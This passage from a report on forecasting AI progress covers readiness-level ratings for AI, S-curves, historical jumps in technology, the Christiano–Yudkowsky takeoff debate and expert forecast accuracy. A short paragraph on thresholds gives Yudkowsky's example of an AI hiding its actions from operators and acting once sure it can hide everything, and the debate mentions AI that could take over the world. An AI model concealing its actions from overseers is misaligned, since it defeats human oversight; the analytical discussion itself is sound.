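Internal records also reflect each company's circumstances. OpenAI paused some of its training during the summer, and Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. The companies choose what to measure and publish, and they have not yet published the same measures for the same period. Anthropic's index compares its models with their predecessors, whereas OpenAI's success rates describe a changing mix of daily requests, so one cannot substitute for the other. Neither measure covers the Chinese developers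 or the smaller companies behind the frontier.

METR's result is a good reason for forecasts of the field to give faster scenarios more weight, but not to double the slope of the public trend. A stronger case would need the same acceleration at several companies, measured by when staff first used each model. The acceleration would also have to last long enough that neither a single large training run nor a period of catching up could explain it.

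## Ratings of technological maturity

Engineers judge how mature a technology is by where it has worked, whether on paper, in a laboratory, in a realistic trial or in ordinary use. People must be able to get a good result repeatedly in the setting where they need it, not just once in a test.

Stan Sadin of NASA devised the first scale for rating technological maturity in 1974 to help the agency decide which technologies were ready for a space mission. His scale had seven levels. NASA later extended it to nine, and the European Commission adapted it for its research funding. Each level is called a technology readiness level (TRL).

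| Level | What engineers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles |
| 2 | A possible application |
| 3 | A first experiment that supports the idea |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Parts that work together in realistic conditions |
| 6 | A prototype that works in realistic conditions |
| 7 | A prototype that works in its real setting |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests |
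| 9 | A finished system that works in ordinary use |

### Readiness and generality

*Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) applied the scale to twelve AI technologies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A second edition, *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), updated the ratings and added four more technologies.

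A broad category like "cleaning robots" has no single readiness level, because some cleaning jobs are easy and others are very hard. Robots that vacuum floors have been on sale since about 2001 and are at level 9. In both editions, robots that handle varied household objects, for example when folding laundry, were at level 3, and a robot that could do most household chores was at level 1.

The two reports therefore rate each technology at several levels of generality. Each broader version of a technology must do everything the narrower one does, and more. A readiness-versus-generality chart plots the TRL as height, with generality increasing from left to right. The lines fall because narrow systems reach level 9 and general ones stay low. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), a journal version of the first report, describes the two axes as a technology's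 depth and breadth.

The researchers based their first ratings on scientific papers and products. They rated the best company or research team in the world, not the average one, because digital methods spread quickly. A panel of specialists then reviewed the ratings, and the researchers gave a range where the evidence was unclear or opinions differed.

Maturity can trail far behind capability, as it has in speech recognition. In about 2017, systems matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Five years later, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still rated the transcription of free conversation at levels 3 to 7 when the audio involved noise, accents, distant microphones and several speakers.

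### Self-driving cars

The ratings for self-driving cars use an industry standard with six levels of automation. The two editions give these TRLs:

| Level of automation | What the driver must do | TRL in 2020 | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Drive or supervise at all times | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | Take over when the car asks | 8 (5–7 in the chart's caption) | 7 on average, ranging from 5 to 9 |
| 4 | Nothing, within a limited set of conditions | 5–7 | 4–7, most often 5 |
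| 5 | Nothing, anywhere a typical driver could go | 1–3 | 2–4 |

Two of the ratings fell between the editions, although the cars had not got worse. For level 3 automation, the 2022 edition rated features separately, with systems for traffic jams at TRL 9, after Honda won approval for one in Japan in November 2020, and systems for motorway speeds at TRL 5 to 7. The average therefore depends on which features the researchers included. Even a single feature can have more than one rating, since a parking system that needs no driver by day may need one as a backup at night.

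The level 4 rating also depends on what counts as ordinary use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no commercial level 4 system existed, because the law did not yet allow for one. Yet they also described Waymo's driverless taxis, which had been carrying the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2020. Their rule was to rate the best company, so this service arguably deserved an 8 or 9, at least for the wide, sunny streets where it ran. They seem to have considered the service too small and its conditions too easy to count.

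### Virtual assistants

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared ratings of virtual assistants over three decades. They put the narrowest version, which answers predetermined written questions on one subject, at level 9 in 2020. The middle version answers spoken questions on many subjects. The most general one can discuss anything, learns its user's habits and acts before the user asks.

The middle version rose from levels 1–3 in the 1990s to 3–7 in the 2000s and 7–9 in the 2010s, after Apple launched Siri in 2011. The midpoints of these ranges are 2, 5 and 8, a rise of three levels per decade. This even rise doesn't measure a rate of progress, because TRLs are ranks, like places in a race, and the step from 3 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9. The last step may take weeks for software and years for a spacecraft.

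A forecaster who trusted the pattern of three levels per decade would have expected the most general version, which stood at levels 1–3 in 2020, to reach levels 7–9 in about 2040. That forecast would have been badly wrong. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could hold a written conversation on almost any subject. It did not yet learn its users' habits or act unprompted, but OpenAI added memory in 2024 and, in September 2025, a feature that prepares material overnight before the user asks for it.

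### Forecasts from the charts

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at the shape of each line instead of making a forecast of that kind. If a line is nearly flat, the basic ideas probably exist already and progress towards more general versions should be smooth. If it drops steeply, the next version may need discoveries that take a long time. By this reasoning, self-driving cars and facial recognition looked promising in 2020, while household robots, negotiating programs and expert systems (programs that reason from stored knowledge) looked much harder.

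The optimism about self-driving cars was roughly right. By April 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. However, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

The pessimism about household robots also proved justified for several years. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot, but planned for remote human operators to guide it through chores it had not yet learned.

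The rule failed for virtual assistants. Their line dropped steeply after the middle version, which implied slow progress under the rule. But the researchers also wrote that the most general version "may be changing rapidly", because companies were investing heavily and simpler assistants were already widespread. This second forecast, which they based on knowledge of the industry rather than the shape of the line, was right.

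The chart for large language models was a better warning. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated these models highly for a wide range of language tasks and noted that GPT-3 could answer questions, write essays and summarise long texts. Yet they left open-ended assistants at levels 1–3. What the assistants lacked came from language models, a neighbouring technology that was already quite mature, and nobody could see this from the assistants' chart alone.

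The shape of a line also depends on how the researchers define the versions. They acknowledge that splitting one demanding version into two or three smaller steps can turn a steep drop into a gentle slope. If they had added an assistant that converses freely but does not anticipate its user's needs, the same technology would have looked more promising. They also write that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which capabilities and products will become real.

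Technology companies can also take a product through the levels very quickly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite BERT, a language model that Google's researchers published in 2018 and Google was using in its search engine within about a year. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a software product is many years away.

### S-curves

Forecasters often assume that a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit, so that a graph of its performance would look like a stretched S. The highest TRL, level 9, means only that a technology works in ordinary use, not that it has reached the top of this curve. Machine translation that needs no human help was at level 9 in 2022 while new neural networks were still improving it quickly.

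The position is hard to find from performance data as well, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. With a ceiling of K, its value after t years is

value = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t))

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
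| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three years the two S-curves differ by 6%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI. A forecaster at that point could fit either curve to the data and predict 91 or 506 for year ten. With a ceiling of 100, progress judged only by the size of each year's gain appears to speed up until the measure reaches 50, between the sixth and seventh years.

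It is much easier to judge how close a technology is to its limit when the limit is known in advance, as it is for a benchmark that ends at 100%. Nobody knows the limit for METR's time horizon or for the compute that a company can buy. The limit can also move when engineers adopt a new method, as happened in speech recognition in 2011. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then rise in sharp steps, rather than follow a single S-curve. A flat stretch is therefore poor evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

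### Newer rating schemes

Other researchers have designed scales specifically for AI. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Lavin and colleagues adapt the NASA scale to individual software projects and add a level 0 for basic research. A project's team reviews its code, data and risks before the project moves up a level. If a problem appears, for example because real data differ from the training data, the project returns to an earlier level. Letting projects move back suits AI better than a scale that only goes up, but the scale is more useful for managing a project than for tracking the field from outside.

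Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems by comparing them with people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They classed AlphaFold as superhuman at its one task and ChatGPT as "emerging", the lowest level above no AI, at general tasks. Their scale measures capability rather than maturity, because it deliberately leaves out whether a system has been put into use.

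The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and handling objects. Each ability has a five-level scale, and level 5 means AI matches the full range of the human ability. The OECD rated the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 for every ability. Almost all reasoning models came out later, so the ratings are already of little use for judging current systems.

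| Scheme | What experts rate | Scale | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre charts | A technology, in narrow and general versions | 1–9 | Works in ordinary use |
| Lavin and colleagues | One machine-learning project | 0–9 | In use, with continued monitoring |
| Levels of AGI | A system's performance compared with people's | 0–5 | Outperforms everyone |
| OECD indicators | The best AI systems on nine human abilities | 1–5 | Matches the full human ability |

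The same product can be near the top of one scale and the bottom of another. Over 100 million people used ChatGPT in 2023, which would justify a TRL of 9 for a general chatbot. Morris and colleagues gave it a 1 out of 5. Both ratings are reasonable, since a product can be useful to many people without matching a skilled adult at most tasks.

Kwon, Denain and Ho take a more detailed approach in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), which is modelled on the American government's database of occupations. They divide AI research into more than 60 tasks and rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If they repeat the ratings, forecasters could track the share of tasks that AI has automated. The ratings so far rest on the judgement of these three people, who describe the list as a first attempt.

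### How far to trust the ratings

Readiness levels are coarse, and the scale ends where reliability starts to matter most. A translation program that makes ten serious errors a page and one that makes a single error in a hundred pages can both be at level 9. Like a saturated benchmark, the scale can't measure further improvement once a technology reaches that level. The chart still shows progress if a more general version moves up, but not if the existing version becomes more reliable.

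Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered using benchmark scores to make the ratings more exact. They judged that success in an Atari game would be evidence for level 5 or 6, because a game is a simulated setting. Success in a contest with real business data could support level 8. But an overall score does not show where a program fails. A face recognition program that gets 70% of test images right may be ready for a well-lit passport gate and useless on a street camera if nearly all its errors are on blurred pictures. The researchers suggest requiring a score of around 99%, and even that would not help if developers had tuned the program to the test.

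Expert judgement adds its own errors. Ten of the 16 panel members for the first edition worked at the same Spanish university as one of the report's authors. Few of the members could have been specialists in any one technology, so the ranges give only a rough idea of how much experts in general would disagree. The panel also missed at least one mistake. The 2022 edition put fully automatic, high-quality translation in restricted fields at levels 1 to 3, although Canada's weather service had used such a program, METEO, to translate its forecasts for about two decades until 2001, with only light correction by human translators.

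Ratings can also influence the work they measure. Many European research grants require a project to reach a certain TRL. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that applicants may solve a simplified version of the problem in one carefully chosen field, earning a high rating with a method that works nowhere else.

The scale's greatest weakness when applied to current AI is that it assumes a fixed purpose. Engineers who build a heat shield know how hot it will get and can test it at that temperature before launch, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its users will ask for. The model's reliability also varies widely between tasks, as OpenAI found with its research agents. A new version may replace the model within months and behave differently, so earlier evidence of reliability may no longer apply.

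Companies also release products before they are dependable. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave Tesla's Autopilot and similar systems a TRL of 9 because they were established commercial products, but noted that some drivers had relied on them too much, with fatal results. On the NASA scale, use is the final proof that a system works, but companies can release software quickly and repair it later, so its use may show only that a company was willing to sell it.

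Maturity ratings do not measure market success. The 2022 edition cited IBM's Watson as a system with proven applications in healthcare, although IBM had agreed that January to sell much of its Watson Health business.

### AI on Epoch AI's own work

A more direct way to judge maturity is to give AI systems real work and hold it to an employer's standard. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tried this at their own organisation, as Mantell and Stewart reported in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. They gave six leading models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new studies. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

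None of the models reliably met Epoch AI's standard. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Models that anyone can download and run struggled even with clearly defined tasks.

In a benchmark result from the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra, which shared the highest ECI score at the time, won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, at normal difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. Yet at the hardest setting Astra won only 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. A system can therefore score 98% and still be far from expert play, much as a high TRL may apply only to the narrowest version of a technology.

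Eleven tasks with one attempt each can show that a model is unreliable, but they are too few to show that it is reliable. A model that passed all 11 might still fail almost a quarter of similar tasks, since a model with a 76% success rate would pass all 11 about one time in twenty. The tasks also come from one research organisation with high standards, so the result may not apply to routine office work.

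Epoch AI tested newer models on its own work in November, and again none met the standard, although the highest ECI score had risen in the meantime. Pass/fail results don't show progress below the pass mark. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers proposes testing AI on the same real tasks at regular intervals. Graded results from such tests would show how fast AI is improving as well as whether it meets the standard.

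The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a record so far. It gives AI systems projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, so the failure rate of more than 95% that MIT FutureTech reported is out of date. The log-odds of success rose by 2.0 in those nine months. At that pace, AI systems would complete half of the projects by early 2027 and 90% by the end of that year. But two results aren't enough to tell whether the pace is constant, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways that the first successes did not reveal.

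## Sudden jumps in the history of other technologies

The record of AI progress is too short to show how often very large jumps happen, so forecasters also look at older technologies, some with records going back centuries. The largest collection of such jumps comes from AI Impacts, which searched from 2015 to 2020 for technologies that had suddenly leapt ahead of their past trend. It found ten clear cases in which a single event brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued at length about whether AI is likely to produce another.

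### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible sudden jumps, many from personal contacts and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Discover magazine reported that the group also paid $50 to $500 for good examples. The researchers completed 21 case studies, looking for measures with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest building, and found 37 trends by one count and 38 by another.

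The researchers treated past progress in each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and started a new period wherever the trend had clearly bent. They then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record was. This measure is unreliable when the earlier data are sparse or noisy. On a trend with one data point per century, for example, being a hundred years ahead is not very surprising. They therefore called a jump robust only if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past. Argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in light intensity, but the researchers did not call this jump robust.

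Sixty-three events put some trend at least ten years ahead. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, classed ten of them (listed in the table) as robust jumps of more than a century and five as robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 were in trends too unclear to judge.

| Event | Measure | Change | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
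| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Over a week to less than a day | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 0.1 to 8 words a minute | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | About 1 to 25 miles | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner | 351 |
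| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 to 1,067 metres | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 to about 10,000 knots | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

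Large jumps are not always important. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The size of a jump can also depend on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that accelerating trend, rather than about 400.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

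Nuclear weapons were one of the largest robust jumps. Between the years 800 and 1942, the best explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, an average of one doubling every 571 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a further 11.1 doublings that would have taken about 6,400 years at the old pace.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or over 3,000 with other reasonable choices of trend. On a straight line through the two rounded values, it would equal more than three million years. The exact number means little, but the jump is enormous on any of these trends.

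Nuclear weapons were a jump of thousands of years of progress on one measure, but they may not have made explosive power any cheaper at first. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

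Penicillin, though a famous advance, brought no sudden jump on the measures AI Impacts checked. AI Impacts chose syphilis, one of the drug's main uses, and found no jump in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug worked about as well when patients took it, although it was much more unpleasant. Penicillin may still have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections, which the study did not cover.

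### How rare are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. This share is biased upward as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Some of the trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, and adding a fourth such measure would have produced more jumps but little new information. The researchers also followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps, but this bias is smaller.

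A forecaster usually needs to know how likely the next advance is to be a jump, not whether a field will ever have one. In the same sample, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and trends averaged about one such jump per thousand years. AI Impacts regards the frequency of jumps in its sample as an upper bound, so the next advance in an ordinary technology should be even less likely to be one.

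These two rates imply very different chances of a large jump in AI. Reasoning models set 13 records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. At 1.4% per record, the chance of at least one large jump in that period would be about 17%. At one jump per thousand years, it would be about 0.2%. Neither rate transfers well, because new AI records arrive every few months, whereas many of the historical ones were years or decades apart. Each AI record therefore has less time to get far ahead of the last.

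AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of sudden jumps "extremely low", but AI Impacts had verified only about five examples when it wrote that. After the full survey, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all progress in the trends. A forecaster can reasonably expect the next step to be ordinary, but should not assume that jumps contribute almost nothing in the long run.

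A jump often marks the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them it coincided with a jump of at least ten years. So the rate changed sharply in 14 of the 20 trends with a jump, compared with at most one of the other 18. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

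Large jumps were also more common in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship (11 of 16 trends, counting jumps that were not robust), than in how well a product did its main job (none of six trends). This pattern is what one would expect if progress is smoother where people are trying hardest to improve, but six trends are too few to be sure.

### Christiano: a slightly worse version comes first

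Christiano argues in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If the thing is valuable, many people will already be trying to build it, and one of them will probably finish a slightly worse version first. A slightly worse version of an AI that could transform the world would also be very valuable, so he expects large effects to begin before the most powerful systems arrive. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay at length.

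He also argues from financial incentives. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and then collect six months of huge profits.

AI Impacts uses similar reasoning to answer the worry that progress could jump because companies can copy a new AI system onto many computers at once. Companies can do that with any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but little changes because most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

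The argument is weaker where few people have been trying, or where a worse version is impossible. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are such a case. His *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* explains that physics allows only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A chain reaction also makes it hard to build a cheap, weak nuclear bomb. He therefore thinks his view makes no strong prediction about this case.

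Nuclear weapons had not attracted decades of investment either. Physicists began to think them plausible only in about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on them. The spending may explain some of the speed, but AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the sudden jump may also explain why the spending was so concentrated. If everyone can see that a project will need a vast sum before it produces anything, nobody has a reason to spend a little on it each year.

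### Yudkowsky: forerunners may have no effect

Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful AI will have forerunners, but denies that their effects will be proportional to how nearly complete they are. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the final system's ability, because the missing idea may be what makes the others useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He adds that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions.

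His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost none if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems that improve themselves could cross a similar threshold, from gains that die out to gains that build on each other.

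Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the analogy with AI concerns a single reactor's quick change from nearly inert to highly reactive. This is a different event from the leap in nuclear weapons' explosive power, which came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Evidence about one is not evidence about the other, so a forecaster who cites "nuclear weapons" should specify which event they mean.

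Yudkowsky also relies heavily on human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not built even part of a spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows what is possible, since a fairly small change to a brain opened up a very wide range of new skills. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than greater individual intelligence. But language could itself be the kind of missing piece Yudkowsky has in mind, so this doesn't fully answer him.

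The main question is where most of the improvement will come from. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which gives the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, contrasts existing systems that keep improving along their own curves with new systems on much steeper ones. A steeper curve doesn't have to produce a jump. If the new technology starts out worse and competes from the beginning, the best performance so far starts to rise faster once the new technology takes the lead. A jump occurs only if something keeps the new technology from competing until it is already far ahead.

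### Across the Atlantic in 1919

That is what happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, and the fastest liners did not reach that average speed until 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

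But the first aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range was still too short to cross the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours in June 1919, all those gains in speed entered the crossing-time record at once.

Both sides can claim some support from the history of transatlantic flight. As Christiano would expect, worse aeroplanes came first, many people were working to improve them, and their speed and range rose over the years. But as Yudkowsky would expect, those earlier aeroplanes didn't make Atlantic travel any faster, because an aeroplane with 90% of the necessary range can't make the crossing.

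A forecaster who extended the trend in ship speeds would have been wrong by about 350 years, but one who followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen the change coming. Before the First World War, the *Daily Mail* had already offered a prize for flying across the Atlantic. Long-range missiles were even easier to foresee. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest aircraft able to carry a weapon across in 1945 flew at 288. If missiles reached that range before aircraft became much faster, the record speed had to rise at least 24-fold.

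For AI, this suggests tracking the ability that limits a system as well as the result people care about. This works only if forecasters know which ability that is, and part of Yudkowsky's worry is that nobody will recognise it in advance.

### Smooth metrics and smooth consequences

The speed record jumped in 1919, but ordinary travel changed gradually. Regular passenger flights by aeroplane across the Atlantic began only in 1939, and ships carried most passengers until the late 1950s. Early aeroplanes were too expensive, too small and too dangerous to replace liners.

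From August 1945, a single aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, which had previously taken hundreds of aircraft. The cost of a given amount of explosive power did not suddenly fall, however. Christiano estimates that nuclear bombs took about four years after the war to become much cheaper to use than conventional ones. Military planners who followed only the cost of explosives would have missed the most important change, in how much one aircraft could destroy.

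AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements on them. It recommends looking for measures that don't change abruptly, since these are easier to forecast. Yudkowsky objects that people can always find some part of the process that was continuous after the fact. A claim that progress is smooth is therefore worth little unless the person making it names the measure beforehand.

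Thresholds can also lie outside the technology. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would still hold back, because it would expect them to catch it. An AI that was certain it could hide everything might act, so a small difference in ability could lead to a very large difference in behaviour. Laws can instead delay consequences, since an AI that could build houses cheaply would change little where the law forbids building them.

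### What each view predicts

Christiano forecasts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of 2.8% a year, while doubling in four years would take 19%. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay roughly normal until a very powerful AI suddenly ends the world as we know it, partly because regulation and slow adoption would limit the effects of weaker systems.

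Both views therefore allow ordinary economic growth for now, and a decisive test may come too late to be useful. Capability trends provide an earlier but weaker test. On Christiano's view, measures on which many companies compete will stay close to their trends, and small commercial uses of an ability will come before large ones. On Yudkowsky's view, long smooth stretches are also possible, but sudden breaks are more likely. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024 and AI Impacts' findings of no substantial jump in chess or image recognition both fit Christiano's view slightly better. This evidence does not show what will happen at a threshold that no system has reached.

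Unlike nuclear weapons in 1939, AI has had years of heavy investment from companies, and weaker versions are already useful and widely sold. Both differences favour Christiano's view. They are good reasons to expect a broad index of AI capabilities to avoid a jump worth a century of progress, but much weaker reasons to expect no sudden jumps on tasks where partial success is worth nothing. For those tasks, the general base rate of jumps matters less than how far current systems are from the threshold for success and how fast they are approaching it.

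## Expert forecasts and how they turned out

Nobody can yet say whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about economic growth, but many narrower predictions about AI have reached their deadlines. Forecasters who knew the record of past progress often underestimated benchmark scores, especially in mathematics. Most well-known public predictions that AI would soon match or replace people gave dates that were too early.

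### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts. They gave a probability for every range of scores, so Steinhardt could check whether they had at least considered a surprising result possible.

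*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. MATH is a set of competition problems that require a worked-out answer rather than a multiple-choice one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

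The forecasters had put almost no probability on the results that occurred on MATH and MMLU. The size of the miss on MATH depended on a single day, because Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so one day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% by 2025, and Minerva did so about three years earlier.

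Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave a 75% chance that the MATH score would be about 50% or less even in 2026. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecast for 2025 was too optimistic.

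Some forecasters did much better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, close to the middle of what he expected. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that had already been published would have given 74.2%.

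Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement in advance, and most of them occurred, although he forgot that new models would also train on more data. This suggests that his knowledge of the field helped him forecast well, but two questions are too few to rule out luck. A good forecast for the next year also did not imply a good one for later years. The contest's original forecast for MATH in June 2025 was just over 50%, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached about 95% in September 2024.

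### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

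Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the specialists had given a 21% probability to results as high as those achieved on MATH, 25% on MMLU, and 44% on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

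Some of the gap between the groups may reflect who had read the latest news. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt points out that Minerva came out at about that time and that the specialists may have heard of it.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The median forecast therefore doesn't show how widely the experts' views differ.

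In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

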